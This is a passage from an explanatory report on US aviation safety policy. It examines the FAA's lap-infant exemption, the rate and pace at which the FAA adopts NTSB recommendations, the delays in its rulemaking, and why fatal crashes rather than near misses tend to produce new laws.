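The miles differ partly because Newman and colleagues subtracted the drive to the airport and allowed for trips with connecting flights. The last row accounts for the risk of a plane crash, which a family avoids by driving. At the accident rates of the 1980s and 1990s, that risk equaled the risk of driving 135 miles, almost half of the 300 that Newman and colleagues assumed. By 2011 airlines were so much safer that it would have equaled the risk of driving only a few miles, so the FAA's decision to ignore it made little difference.

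The difference in death rates comes partly from an FAA mistake. The FAA multiplied its highway rate by 0.53, which it described as Newman's estimate for the age, sobriety and caution of parents. In Newman's paper, 0.53 is the factor for driving on rural interstates. The factors for drivers are 0.7 for being about 30 years old and 0.6 for not drinking, which multiply to 0.42. The FAA had already used interstate death rates, so it counted the safer roads twice and didn't adjust for the safer drivers. Using 0.42 instead would reduce its 72 deaths to about 57, which doesn't change the conclusion.

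The two estimates of infants saved also differ, by about four to one, because flying became safer. The FAA put the death rate for the four years to 2011 at 0.3 per 100 million people carried. That seems too low, since the Colgan Air crash of 2009 alone would bring it to nearly 2. But even at 2, Newman's method gives only about one infant saved every 30 years, and a rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about 0.2 percent of families drove instead. The two methods agree closely at that rate, partly by luck and partly because each fall in the airline accident rate leaves fewer deaths for child seats to prevent, while driving remains dangerous.

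### Would families really drive?

The weakest part of the FAA's calculation is its estimate of how families respond to price, because the FAA assumed the diversion rates rather than measuring them. It justified them partly by noting that 95 percent of all trips under 500 miles already go by road. But families who fly such distances have already chosen not to drive, and the FAA itself mentioned that they might do so for convenience, urgency or safety. They may be less willing to switch than the average traveler.

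The FAA also cited research in which a 1 percent rise in ticket prices on short routes cut demand by 1.74 percent. At that rate, a 45 percent rise would cut demand by more than three-quarters, so a diversion rate of one-third looks modest. But the FAA described the finding as evidence of competition among airlines, and passengers who change airlines or stay home don't add to road deaths.

So 14 percent could easily be wrong, but a true figure below 0.2 percent is much less plausible. It would mean that a 45 percent fare increase led fewer than one family in 500 to drive instead of fly. The NTSB's doubts in 1995 were more serious, because flying was more dangerous then and the break-even point was higher.

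Requiring child seats would not be cost-effective even if no families drove instead of flying. Newman and colleagues calculated that the rule would cost $6.4 million per death prevented for every dollar it added to the price of an infant's round trip. If the infant's ticket cost $200, that would be about $1.3 billion per death prevented, more than a hundred times the FAA's estimate for fuel-tank inerting.

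### Cheaper seats

Supporters of a rule argue that airlines could discount infant tickets or give away empty seats. Many airlines already sold infant seats at half price in 2005. The FAA replied that airlines were filling 83 percent of their seats, and more on busy routes, so most families would pay the full fare.

Discounting infant tickets would prevent only some of the diversion to driving. If diversion is proportional to the price increase, half-price tickets would reduce the FAA's estimate of 72 deaths to 36. To break even, an infant's ticket would have to cost about 1.4 percent of an adult's, or roughly $4 when the adult fare is $300. Airlines could also spread the cost over all passengers by raising every fare about 1 percent. But if other travelers were as sensitive to price as parents, about as many paying passengers would switch to driving as if parents bore the whole cost. Business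 travelers are probably less sensitive, so spreading the cost might help somewhat.

In its 1995 report, the FAA considered letting families reserve the adjacent seat for an infant whenever the flight had room, and found this far better than requiring child seats. Parents could use a child seat without buying another ticket, and the airline would lose no revenue because the seat would otherwise be empty. On a full flight, the infant would still sit on a lap.

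Anthony Brickhouse, a crash investigator, told CNN that to understand the FAA's decisions people should "follow the money". By the FAA's own numbers, though, airlines might gain from a rule requiring infants to have their own seats. For every 100 families with an infant, airlines now sell 220 tickets. If 14 of those families drove instead and the other 86 bought a seat for the baby, airlines would sell 275, minus the tickets lost because some families stayed home.

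### Turbulence

Both models compare deaths, but a lap child is also at risk on flights that don't crash. In 2017 turbulence threw a child several rows from her mother on an Embraer 170, though the child was unhurt. *Flying with Children*, the FAA's advice page for parents, warns that arms can't hold a child securely in unexpected turbulence. It cites a 2019 study that found unrestrained lap children are prone to injury, particularly during meal service.

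Counting injuries would probably strengthen the FAA's case. From 2004 to 2009, passenger vehicles had 85 serious injuries for every death, while US airlines had about one. Even after allowing for safer roads and drivers, the FAA expected diversion to driving to cause about 1,400 serious injuries in ten years. This comparison leaves out minor injuries in turbulence. Nobody has published a count of those that child seats would prevent, but it would take a great many to balance 1,400 serious injuries.

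A harness that fastens the infant to the parent's seat belt would need no extra ticket and might prevent some of these injuries. The FAA doesn't allow such harnesses during takeoff and landing, because in a crash the adult could crush the child against the seat in front. It also forbids cloth baby carriers at those times. In *Allow Carriers on Planes*, Kaufman (2026) calls for the FAA to lift that restriction.

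### Equal protection

Some critics reject the comparison. *Babies Have a Right to a Safe Seat with proper Restraints* (2023) points out that the law requires a seat and restraints for everyone except children under two, who are least able to protect themselves. On this view, the FAA is leaving known passengers unprotected because of what other families might do.

The reply is that babies would also be in the cars. If a restrained infant faces half the risk of the other occupants, about 13 of the FAA's 72 road deaths would be infants, many more than the one infant that child seats might save. In an editorial published alongside Newman's paper, David Bishai, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins, wrote that these children "really die", but that such a death "will not haunt anybody in the world of aviation safety" (quoted in UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths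 it prevents*, 2003).

Critics could answer that the FAA applies its diversion argument inconsistently. Letting two-year-olds fly free on laps would also make flying cheaper for their families and lead some of them to fly instead of drive, yet the FAA requires a seat from the second birthday. Older children are heavier and harder to hold, which might justify the limit, but the FAA's paper assumes the limit without comparing the risks above and below it.

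### Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 climbing through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Four bolts that should have secured the panel had been missing since the airplane left Boeing's factory. Three of the 177 people aboard were infants on laps. One mother told a flight attendant she thought her son had blown out of the hole, according to interview transcripts quoted by CNN. He had not, and none of the three infants was hurt.

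The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) notes that the adults holding the infants sat at least five rows from the hole. The escaping air pulled clothes and belongings from passengers sitting closer. At a higher altitude, where the pressure difference is greater, an adult near the hole would have been less likely to keep hold of a child.

In 2025 the NTSB restated three recommendations it had first made in 2021. They were milder than requiring seats for infants, which the FAA had already refused to do several times, most recently after the NTSB repeated that request in 2010. CNN mistakenly reported that the Board had made the request again. In its report, the Board did criticize the FAA for relying on persuasion, which it found leaves children under two with "a lower level of safety" than adults wearing seat belts.

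The first is a request for the FAA to study what affects caregivers' decisions about using child restraints on airliners with children under 2, to understand the challenges of using them, and to publish the findings. The second is for the FAA to use those findings to direct its efforts to increase child restraint use. The third is for three airline associations to run a program with their members to increase use and to collect data on whether it works. The NTSB had pointed out in 2021 that the FAA had never evaluated its education campaign, so nobody could say whether more parents were using child seats.

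The day after the NTSB's June 2025 meeting, the FAA told CNN that it would "carefully consider" the recommendations. It repeated that a child seat is safer than a lap and again raised the concern about driving. The FAA had started work on the two recommendations, so the NTSB rated its response acceptable but unfinished. By then the FAA had updated its website with three animated videos urging parents to use child seats, according to Safe Ride News' *FAA Updates Webpage on Flying with Children* (2025). One advantage of persuading parents rather than requiring child seats is that a family unable to afford another ticket can still fly.

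Researchers have begun to ask parents about their choices. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding Child Restraint System Use on Airplanes* describes a survey of 786 caregivers who had recently flown with a child aged five or younger. Researchers could also ask caregivers whether they would have driven if they had needed another ticket, though Newman and colleagues warned that the answers might not match what people would do. The exception for lap infants was still in force in September 2026, when Kaufman praised it as one of his favorite examples of thoughtful rulemaking.

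## How long do NTSB recommendations wait, and why are some refused?

The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 safety recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. They go to regulators, manufacturers, operators, unions and others, none of whom has to adopt them. Most are eventually adopted, but the FAA has refused some for decades, including those on child seats, and taken many years to carry out others it accepted.

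### From request to closed file

The NTSB can issue a recommendation at any point in an investigation. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation then has 90 days to reply in writing. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The reply must include the department's own proposed timetable for whatever it will adopt and reasons for whatever it won't. If the department misses a date on an airline recommendation, it has to explain why in a yearly report to Congress.

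In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced the procedures it had used since 1994 for replying to NTSB recommendations. Its agencies, including the FAA, must answer urgent recommendations within 30 days and meet with the NTSB at least quarterly. They must also tell the department's leaders about any recommendation at an impasse over "regulatory costs".

The NTSB rates each reply and keeps the recommendation open until the recipient finishes the work or the NTSB gives up. The table gives the main ratings, as the NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines them.

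| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the NTSB asked, or something equally good |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or is acting too slowly |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the NTSB asked |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees, and the NTSB sees no point in arguing further |
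| Closed, reconsidered | The NTSB accepts the recipient's reasons for refusing |
| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation replaces this one |

In September 2026, the NTSB rated as unacceptable 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations on the 2025 midair collision near Washington (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). One of the 11 replies concerned ADS-B In, equipment that displays nearby aircraft in the cockpit. The FAA had not agreed to require it.

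If a recipient does not act, the NTSB can reiterate the recommendation after a later accident. It has done so five times with a 2016 recommendation for flight data recorders and monitoring on charter and other for-hire flights. Reiterating a recommendation draws attention to it but does not require the FAA to adopt it.

The NTSB began a Most Wanted List in 1990 to publicize its priorities. The U.S. Department of Transportation had to report to Congress each year on what it was doing about the list. The NTSB (2023) retired the list at the end of 2023, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the agency could "more nimbly advocate" without it. Congress repealed the reporting requirement in May 2024.

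### How many the FAA adopts

By early 2007, recipients in all kinds of transport had carried out 82 percent of the NTSB's recommendations since 1967, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2007). The FAA's record since 2000 looks somewhat worse.

*Up in the Air*, by the journalists Featherston, Sterman and colleagues for the news organization InvestigateTV, analyzed the NTSB's database from 2000 onward with help from Indiana University. Of 1,752 aviation recommendations, 1,396 went to the FAA. Nearly a quarter of those ended as "closed, unacceptable" or were replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. Another 187 were still open, about a third of them with an unacceptable response. Fifteen had been open for more than ten years.

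That quarter only approximates a refusal rate, because the NTSB can supersede a recommendation even when the FAA has been responding well to it. The 1,396 also include open recommendations, which have no outcome yet. Without those, the share rises to about 29 percent. The other 70 percent or so are mostly recommendations that the FAA adopted, along with some that the NTSB withdrew or that events overtook.

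The FAA partly carried out some of the recommendations that the NTSB closed as unacceptable. In 2006 a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, while trying to take off from the wrong runway, killing 49 people. The NTSB sent the FAA 11 recommendations, and the FAA carried out most of them. The NTSB closed two as unacceptable because the FAA applied the changes to airlines but not to other for-hire flights. One of these was for equipment that warns pilots when they line up on the wrong runway.

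The latest annual figures are less favorable to the FAA. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists nine recommendations to the FAA closed as acceptable that year and six closed as unacceptable, a success rate of 60 percent. The rate for all recipients was 90 percent. Another 60 recommendations to the FAA were open with an unacceptable response at the end of the year.

The NTSB says only that closing a recommendation "usually takes several years". A rough average comes from dividing the number of open recommendations by the number issued each year. The FAA received about 56 a year between 2000 and 2025, so the average wait would be

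187 / 56 ≈ 3.3 years

This estimate assumes that recommendations arrive and close at a steady pace, but they did not in 2025. At that year's pace of 15 closures, clearing the FAA's 187 open recommendations would take more than 12 years.

### Where the rulemaking time goes

Even when the FAA agrees with a recommendation, it may need to write a new rule. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) measured how long that took for 76 "significant" rules that the FAA worked on between fiscal years 1995 and 2000. Significant rules are those with large economic effects or major policy questions.

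Twelve of the projects came from NTSB recommendations and 20 from orders by Congress. The FAA began work within six months on about a third of the recommendations and 60 percent of the orders. It took at least five years to begin work on another third of the recommendations and a quarter of the orders. These figures understate the delay, because GAO could time only the recommendations on which the FAA eventually started a rule.

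The FAA finished 29 of the 76 rules during the period. Half of those took more than two and a half years from the formal start to publication, six took at least ten years, and the slowest took almost 15. The longest stage was usually the first, in which staff drafted the proposal and its economic analysis and got it approved. This stage took a median of about 20 months, during which the public had not yet seen the proposal. Congress had given the department 45 days for its review, but the department's approval alone took a median of about four months for each proposed or final rule, including the time the FAA spent answering the department's comments.

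In 1996 Congress also gave the FAA 16 months to finish a rule after public comments closed. The FAA met that deadline for 7 of 18 rules. The Environmental Protection Agency, the Food and Drug Administration and two other agencies took about as long as the FAA at this stage.

In 1998 the FAA tried to speed up its rulemaking. It created a steering committee of senior managers to set priorities, a council to manage the daily work, a manual with target times, and a computer system to track each rule, but rulemaking then became slower.

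| Measure | 1995–1997 | 1998–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from start to proposal | 16.5 months | 20.4 months |
| Median time from end of comments to final rule | 14 months | 16.3 months |
| Median time for department approval | 125 days | 130 days |
| Proposals within the 1998 target of 450 days | 47% | 19% |
| Final rules published | 18 | 11 |

GAO concluded that the FAA had carried out only part of its reform. Managers were supposed to choose priorities, but the number of top-priority rules grew from 35 to 49. The tracking system had complete data only on the most urgent projects. Staff learned the new process but got no further training, and most told GAO that nobody evaluated them on finishing rules on time. Fewer than 20 percent agreed that the FAA had made the changes it needed.

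Well-publicized accidents, NTSB recommendations and orders from Congress kept adding urgent projects, so managers took staff off rules already under way. A quick response to one crash can therefore delay a rule that might have prevented another.

The department reasonably objected that some of the rules GAO counted had begun before the reforms. Rules took years to finish, so many of those published in the three years after the reforms must have started earlier, and finishing old, stalled projects would have raised the median. The samples were also small. GAO's figures show that rulemaking remained slow, but not that the reforms made it slower.

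The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the causes in July 2000. The department had taken as long as 12 years to issue significant rules, the inspector general found, partly because its leaders were slow to make decisions and set priorities.

### ValuJet 592

In its best-known refusal on grounds of cost, the FAA rejected the NTSB's 1988 request for smoke detectors and extinguishers in cargo holds. It required them only after the ValuJet 592 fire in 1996.

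GAO's 2001 report listed fire standards for cargo compartments among the issues that "emerged after the Valujet crash", although the issue had emerged by 1988. Refused recommendations are easy to forget. Even the department's 2026 procedures require agencies to send the NTSB regular updates only on open recommendations. Once the NTSB closes a recommendation that the FAA refused, those procedures don't require the FAA to check whether its reasons for refusing still hold.

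### The 25-hour voice recorder

When the NTSB asked for longer cockpit voice recordings in 1999, the required minimum was 30 minutes. The FAA raised it to two hours in 2008, according to Airways' *U.S. Mandates 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders*. The Air Current dates the request for 25 hours to 1999 as well, but the FAA dates it to October 2018, after the near miss in San Francisco.

The 2018 request listed 14 events since 2003 in which recorders had overwritten audio that investigators needed. By January 2024, the NTSB had counted at least 14 more, in about a third of the time. Meanwhile, European regulators had required 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built after January 1, 2021.

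The FAA proposed its rule in December 2023 and issued it in February 2026, more than seven years after the request. By then Congress had required the longer recorders on new airliners, so the rule mattered mainly for business jets and other smaller aircraft.

Of the 114 comments on the proposal, 37 raised concerns about privacy. Pilots' unions feared that employers would use the recordings to discipline crews, and that pilots would talk less freely in the cockpit. The FAA answered that its rules already forbid it to use recordings to fine pilots or take away their licenses, but admitted that it had no control over what airlines did with recordings they owned. The FAA did give manufacturers the extra time they requested to certify the equipment on smaller aircraft, allowing three years instead of one.

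Commenters also disputed the cost of refitting existing aircraft. The FAA estimated $582 million, assuming 23,273 aircraft at $25,000 each. The NTSB counted 13,500 such aircraft, and L3Harris, which makes recorders and would profit from a requirement, counted 8,243. At the same price per aircraft, refitting would cost $338 million by the NTSB's count and $206 million by L3Harris's.

In 2024, Congress settled most of the dispute over 25-hour cockpit voice recorders by requiring them on existing airliners. The FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, sets out the current deadlines, which apply only to aircraft that must carry a voice recorder.

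| Aircraft | When it needs a 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| New airliners | If built on or after May 16, 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of at least 59,525 pounds with up to 29 seats | If built on or after February 2, 2027 |
| New lighter aircraft outside airline service | If built on or after February 2, 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By May 16, 2030 |
| Other existing aircraft | No requirement |

Airlines will finish replacing their recorders more than 11 years after the NTSB recommended it. The law on existing airliners takes effect without a further FAA rule.

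### Reasons for refusing

Cost is the easiest reason to trace in the correspondence. Featherston and colleagues searched the letters about recommendations on which the NTSB had rated the FAA's response unacceptable. They found the word "cost" in 90 cases and references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29. Their other figures imply at most about 410 such recommendations, so cost came up in at least a fifth of them. But a letter can mention cost without giving it as the reason for refusing, and a word search misses objections phrased differently.

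Randy Babbitt, who led the FAA from 2009 to 2011, defended the agency to journalists by pointing out that the NTSB doesn't have to weigh costs. That explains why the two agencies often disagree, but not which of them is right about a particular recommendation. The NTSB's freedom to ignore cost is also useful because the FAA has to publish its reasons for rejecting recommendations that seem too expensive, which lets others check its estimates.

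Sometimes the FAA doubts that a recommended remedy would work, as with child seats. GAO found that seven years passed between the NTSB's request for a child-seat rule and the start of rulemaking. The NTSB sometimes accepts the FAA's arguments, which is why it has a "reconsidered" rating. The FAA told Featherston and colleagues that it agrees with "the vast majority" of the NTSB's recommendations, though carrying them out is harder.

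The FAA also blames limited staff. It delayed a study of recorders for small aircraft because of "other rulemaking priorities and associated resource constraints", according to The Air Current. With 49 top-priority rules in 2001, it clearly had more work than it could handle. A staff shortage explains why some rules must wait, but FAA managers still choose which ones.

Industry resistance is hard to separate from the other reasons, because companies usually object that a rule would cost too much or that they need more time. Pilots' unions have also resisted some recommendations, most strongly those for video cameras in airliner cockpits. The voice-recorder rule suggests that objections may do more to delay a rule than to stop it.

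### What acceptance rates hide

An acceptance rate counts every recommendation equally, however hard it is to carry out. In September 2022 a missing lock ring caused a seaplane to crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. The NTSB made three recommendations to the manufacturer, two for changes to its maintenance manual and one to warn operators about unapproved seals. It closed all three as acceptable in April 2026. The changes were worthwhile, but they needed no new rule, economic analysis or public comments. Together they count three times as much in the acceptance rate as the request for 25-hour recorders on new aircraft.

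Easy recommendations also close sooner, so they make up a large share of recent successes while the difficult ones stay open. A fairer measure would be the outcomes, after a decade, of all the recommendations issued in one year, with those that needed a rule counted separately.

The rate also depends on how soon the NTSB closes recommendations that the FAA hasn't satisfied. In 2025 the FAA's rate was 9 out of 15, or 60 percent. If the NTSB had also closed the 60 open recommendations whose responses it considered unacceptable, the rate would have been 9 out of 75, or 12 percent, even though the FAA had done the same work. This is an extreme case, because those 60 had built up over many years and the FAA may still adopt some of them.

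The rate also doesn't show how long a success took or whether people died in the meantime. The NTSB counts fuel-tank inerting among the achievements of its Most Wanted List, although the process took about two decades.

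## Why do crashes produce laws when near misses seldom do?

The FAA refused to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in all cargo holds after a 1988 fire that killed nobody. After the ValuJet fire of 1996, Congress rewrote the FAA's legal mandate within five months, and the FAA required the equipment within two years. The hazard had not changed, but the deaths in the second fire gave politicians a reason to act.

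### How a policy window opens

The usual explanation comes from a 1984 theory by the political scientist John Kingdon, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes. Governments have more problems than they can attend to, and Kingdon described three "streams" that determine which ones they take up. The first contains the problems competing for officials' attention. The second contains solutions specialists have already worked out. The third is politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and how elected officials perceive the public mood. The streams mostly run separately, but new policy becomes likely when an advocate can join all three during a brief "policy window".

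Statistics showing that a problem is getting worse can create an opportunity for new policy, but Kingdon thought most problems also "need a little push". That push can come from a focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event such as a disaster.

Midair collisions show how the streams meet. After the San Diego collision of 1978, Congress had a problem and a worried public, but nobody had a working device to require. *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents* (Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues, 2006) dates the appearance of TCAS, a device that tells pilots how to avoid an approaching aircraft, to 1981. In August 1986 a small plane hit an Aeromexico jet over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people, 15 of them on the ground, according to Origins. The next year Congress ordered the FAA to require TCAS, and airlines had installed it by the end of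 1993.

In 1997 another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, narrowed Kingdon's idea so that researchers could measure it. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The harm is concentrated on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

A near miss can meet most of this definition, because a sign of future harm is enough, but it usually fails the last part. When a United crew descended too low on the way into Dulles in October 1974, the airline and the control tower knew about it, but the public did not. Even when a near miss becomes public, there are no victims or bereaved families, and officials can present the safe landing as proof that the system worked.

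Still, an event can produce a law without killing anyone if enough people see it. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Close calls that killed nobody also led to the 2024 law on 25-hour voice recorders. By then the NTSB had recommended the recorders, and manufacturers were already selling them in Europe.

### Attention without reform

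Many disasters get attention but lead to no change, so Birkland's 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster* examined what turns awareness into policy. A description of the book on SlugBooks lists media attention, importance to much of the public, groups that campaign on the issue, and existing policy ideas. School shootings in the United States meet most of these conditions but seldom lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues, rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem, partly to keep their opponents' proposals off the agenda.

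Passing a law is also different from learning, and Reiners (2007) notes in *Review of Lessons of Disaster* that Birkland treats the two separately. A legislature may respond to a disaster by giving existing programs more money without asking why they failed. DeLeo and colleagues warn against counting such laws as evidence of learning.

Birkland has since become more cautious about the theory. Birkland's 2019 working paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, calls the original version "rather mechanistic" and argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but does not guarantee change. After a disaster, people who want change try to use it to promote proposals they already had, while their opponents try to delay action until the alarm fades and the costs become clearer.

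The theory explains laws better than it predicts them. Birkland concedes that nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until its effects are visible, so a researcher can call a crash a focusing event if it leads to a law and only a potential one otherwise. The theory's list of conditions is more useful, because researchers can check whether a remedy and a group of supporters existed before the crash.

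### Why airline crashes are so effective

Airline crashes attract far more attention than their share of deaths would suggest. In the week of July 14, 1996, road accidents in the United States killed 842 people and the explosion of TWA 800 killed 230. According to Cobb and Primo (2003), in *Plane Crashes and Public Policy*, the opening chapter of *The Plane Truth*, no national news organization covered any of the road accidents, while TWA 800 became the year's top press story. They also cite the aviation researcher Arnold Barnett, who found that in 1988 and 1989 the New York Times gave plane crashes about 8,000 times as much coverage per death as cancer.

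That attention led to demands for action. In a CBS News poll taken days after TWA 800 exploded, 83 percent of regular fliers wanted airlines and the government to spend more on safety even if tickets cost more. Politicians could support this with little government spending, since airlines and their customers would pay for most new requirements. Few organized groups oppose aviation safety, whereas gun laws have powerful opponents. Airlines usually object to the cost or timing of a safety measure, which is harder to do in the weeks after a crash.

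Plane crashes are also unusually likely to yield an identified cause and a proposed remedy. News coverage of a disaster tends to begin with the damage and the victims, then turn to who was to blame and what the government will do. The NTSB investigates the cause in public and issues recommendations, which members of Congress can put into a bill. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted by Cobb and Primo, adds that the victims of crashes are "neither hidden, random, nor delayed" and may include influential people. A polluted water supply might kill as many people, but over decades, and no one could be sure which deaths it caused.

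### Three crashes of the 1990s

Cobb and Primo studied more than two dozen airline crashes of the 1990s, three of them in detail: USAir 427 in 1994, and ValuJet 592 and TWA 800 in 1996. They compared how quickly investigators reached a conclusion, whom the media blamed, how the president, Congress, the airline and the manufacturer responded, and what new regulations followed. According to a press release from the University of Rochester, where Primo taught, they found that crashes change the government's priorities, but the investigations do not always fix problems in the wider system.

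The number of deaths does not explain the differences between the three crashes. All three killed everyone aboard, including 132 people on USAir 427. Yet Lagos and colleagues found that USAir 427 led to fewer hearings and regulatory responses than the 1988 Aloha accident, which killed one person.

A better explanation is how soon a cause and a remedy were available. After ValuJet, investigators quickly suspected the oxygen generators in the hold, and the NTSB had asked for detectors and extinguishers eight years earlier. TWA 800 received even more attention, and President Clinton set up a commission within weeks, but investigators took four years to finish their report and no practical inerting system existed until 2002. The USAir crash was the hardest to explain. Investigators had at first found no cause for a similar Boeing 737 crash in Colorado in 1991, and the NTSB did not attribute the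 USAir crash to the rudder until 1999, long after Congress had turned to other issues.

The cause of the Aloha accident, by contrast, was obvious. Part of an old airplane's roof had torn off, and airlines and manufacturers were already worried about aircraft nearing the end of their design lives. After the accident, Congress held seven hearings on aging aircraft. It passed an aviation research law the same year and the Aging Aircraft Safety Act in 1991.

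Cobb and Primo also separate symbolic responses from substantive ones. The Hill's *If you're afraid of flying there's reason to relax*, a review of their book, cites the change to the FAA's mandate after ValuJet as symbolic, because it let members of Congress show concern but probably would not have prevented the crash. The cargo fire rule, which came more than a year later, was substantive because it put detectors and extinguishers on airplanes. The new mandate could in principle have changed later FAA decisions, but Congress had stated that it did not intend to change how the agency worked.

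Matthew Wald, a New York Times reporter who covered transportation safety, objected in his review *Crash Course* (2004) that Cobb and Primo's book relied mainly on newspaper articles, including some of his own. The FAA does a lot that general newspapers never report, so a study built on their coverage will make the agency look as if it reacts to the news. Wald also found factual errors and complained that Cobb and Primo rarely identified the bigger dangers that the FAA was supposedly neglecting.

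That last complaint is important because Cobb and Primo argue that a crash can be close to a random event and may draw money away from better uses. The evidence they cite gives this only limited support. One estimate puts the median cost of FAA regulations at $23,000 for each year of life saved, which they call "remarkably low". Some rules may have cost far more, but the median suggests that the typical FAA rule was good value, even if a crash had prompted it.

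### Counting hearings and laws

Lagos and colleagues made the broadest count of what followed accidents, finding 139 congressional hearings and 18 laws on aviation safety from 1987 to 2002. They also asked 14 experts which of 137 accidents and incidents involving passenger jets had led to significant changes. Six replied and named 26 events, which the researchers narrowed to 14 "milestone" accidents.

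All 14 accidents killed someone, although the original 137 events included some without deaths. The American Airlines cargo fire of 1988 did not make the final list. This is reasonable evidence that deaths matter, but it cannot show how often a crash leads to reform, because the researchers chose the accidents for their effects. It also provides little evidence about near misses, since the events came from an insurance database that mostly recorded damage and losses.

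Hearings and laws became less common as the accident rate fell. Many of the hearings in the late 1980s were about whether the FAA could oversee an industry that Congress had deregulated in 1978. That worry later subsided, which may partly explain the decline.

Attempts to link a law to a specific crash can also be mistaken. Lagos and colleagues say that a law extending the TCAS deadline was a response to the December 1990 collision of two Northwest airliners on a Detroit runway, but Congress passed the law in December 1989.

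### Four laws and their crashes

The connection is clearer for four major laws, though none of them resulted from a crash alone.

| Accident | Deaths | Law | Time to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWA Flight 6, Missouri, May 1935 | 5 | 1938 act creating the Civil Aeronautics Authority | About 3 years |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | 128 | Federal Aviation Act of 1958 | About 2 years |
| Colgan Air Flight 3407, New York, February 2009 | 50 | 2010 airline safety act | About 18 months |
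| Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, October 2018 and March 2019 | 346 | 2020 aircraft certification act | About 21 months after the second crash |

TWA Flight 6 killed only five people, but one was Bronson Cutting, a senator from New Mexico. The pilot had run low on fuel in fog, after apparent trouble with a radio navigation aid, and hit the ground while looking for a place to land. A Senate subcommittee under Royal Copeland of New York blamed the Bureau of Air Commerce, which then regulated aviation, partly for spending too little on navigation aids. Origins credits the subcommittee's report with a large role in the 1938 reorganization. The new system also regulated fares, which had nothing to do with the crash. Birkland's account would predict this, since a window opened by one problem lets people pass proposals about others.

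The crews of the two airliners that collided over the Grand Canyon had chosen to fly by sight in clear weather and were not in contact with air traffic control. The collision was the first airline accident to kill more than 100 people. Air traffic was growing, airliners were getting bigger and faster, and earlier collisions between civilian and military aircraft had already raised the question of who should control the sky. The 1958 act created the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration. The crash probably hastened a reform that the growth in traffic would eventually have required.

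The 2020 law dealt more directly with the failures investigators had found. Boeing had not told the FAA everything it knew about MCAS, the software involved in both MAX crashes. The law required manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over company employees who do certification work on its behalf. Both crashes happened abroad, but an American manufacturer had built the airplanes and the FAA had approved them.

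### The 1,500-hour requirement

A law passed after a crash can go further than the evidence supports, as the 2010 law did. The NTSB had not asked for the law's 1,500-hour requirement for airline copilots, and the FAA expected little safety gain from it. Both pilots in the Colgan crash already had more than 1,500 hours. The NTSB blamed the captain's wrong response to a stall warning, which suggested a problem with training more than with flight hours.

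An hours requirement was still politically attractive. Voters can understand a minimum number of hours more easily than a change to stall training, and the victims' families campaigned hard for stricter pilot standards. Congress also wrote the requirement so that it would take effect even if the FAA never issued a rule. The Air Current reports that airlines, in their comments on the FAA's draft, warned of a pilot shortage, but the agency had no reason to settle the question because its answer could not change the law.

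Supporters of the hours requirement, including the families and the largest pilots' union, reply that experience builds judgment that a training course cannot. They also point out that after Colgan, no US airline had another crash with dozens of deaths until January 2025. That record does not show that the hours were responsible, because the accident rate had been falling for decades before 2010 and the same law brought new requirements on pilot rest and training.

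### Fewer crashes, less pressure?

If crashes open policy windows, safer flying should mean fewer of them. Birkland looked for the effects of an event in the two years after it. Suppose that crashes big enough to open a window happen at random, once a year on average. The chance that at least one has happened in the past two years is

1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%

If they happen once in ten years, the chance falls to

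1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

These rates are only illustrations, but they show how a reformer could go from nearly always having a recent crash to cite to seldom having one. In 1996, accidents on large US carriers killed 380 people, the most in 11 years. Government Executive's *Flight Safety Worth the Price* (1997) describes the series of task forces and studies that followed. Major US airlines had no deaths in 1993, 1998 or 2002.

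Crashes also become a poorer guide to what needs fixing. *Apparently Safe*, a University of Washington dissertation, argues that regulating in response to accidents worked well when airplanes were simple and a few risks caused most crashes. It works less well in a safe and complicated system, where the next accident may have little in common with the last. The dissertation says the practice survives because it also shows the public that people in charge are paying attention.

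But the pressure to legislate does not disappear as crashes become rare, because rarity is part of why they draw attention. The Colgan crash killed far fewer people than many earlier ones but still led to a major law. Foreign crashes can also prompt legislation, as they did with the MAX law, and public close calls sometimes do, as with the recorder law. After the midair collision near Washington in January 2025, members of Congress again introduced safety bills.

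The lack of repeated crashes may be a larger obstacle to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, which more often follow repeated experience with the same problem. The 1958 act and the TCAS requirement both came after several collisions. When crashes are rare, a hazard may cause only one in a generation, so the rest of the evidence has to come from near misses, most of which the public never hears about.

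## How did airlines and the FAA cut accident risk without new rules?

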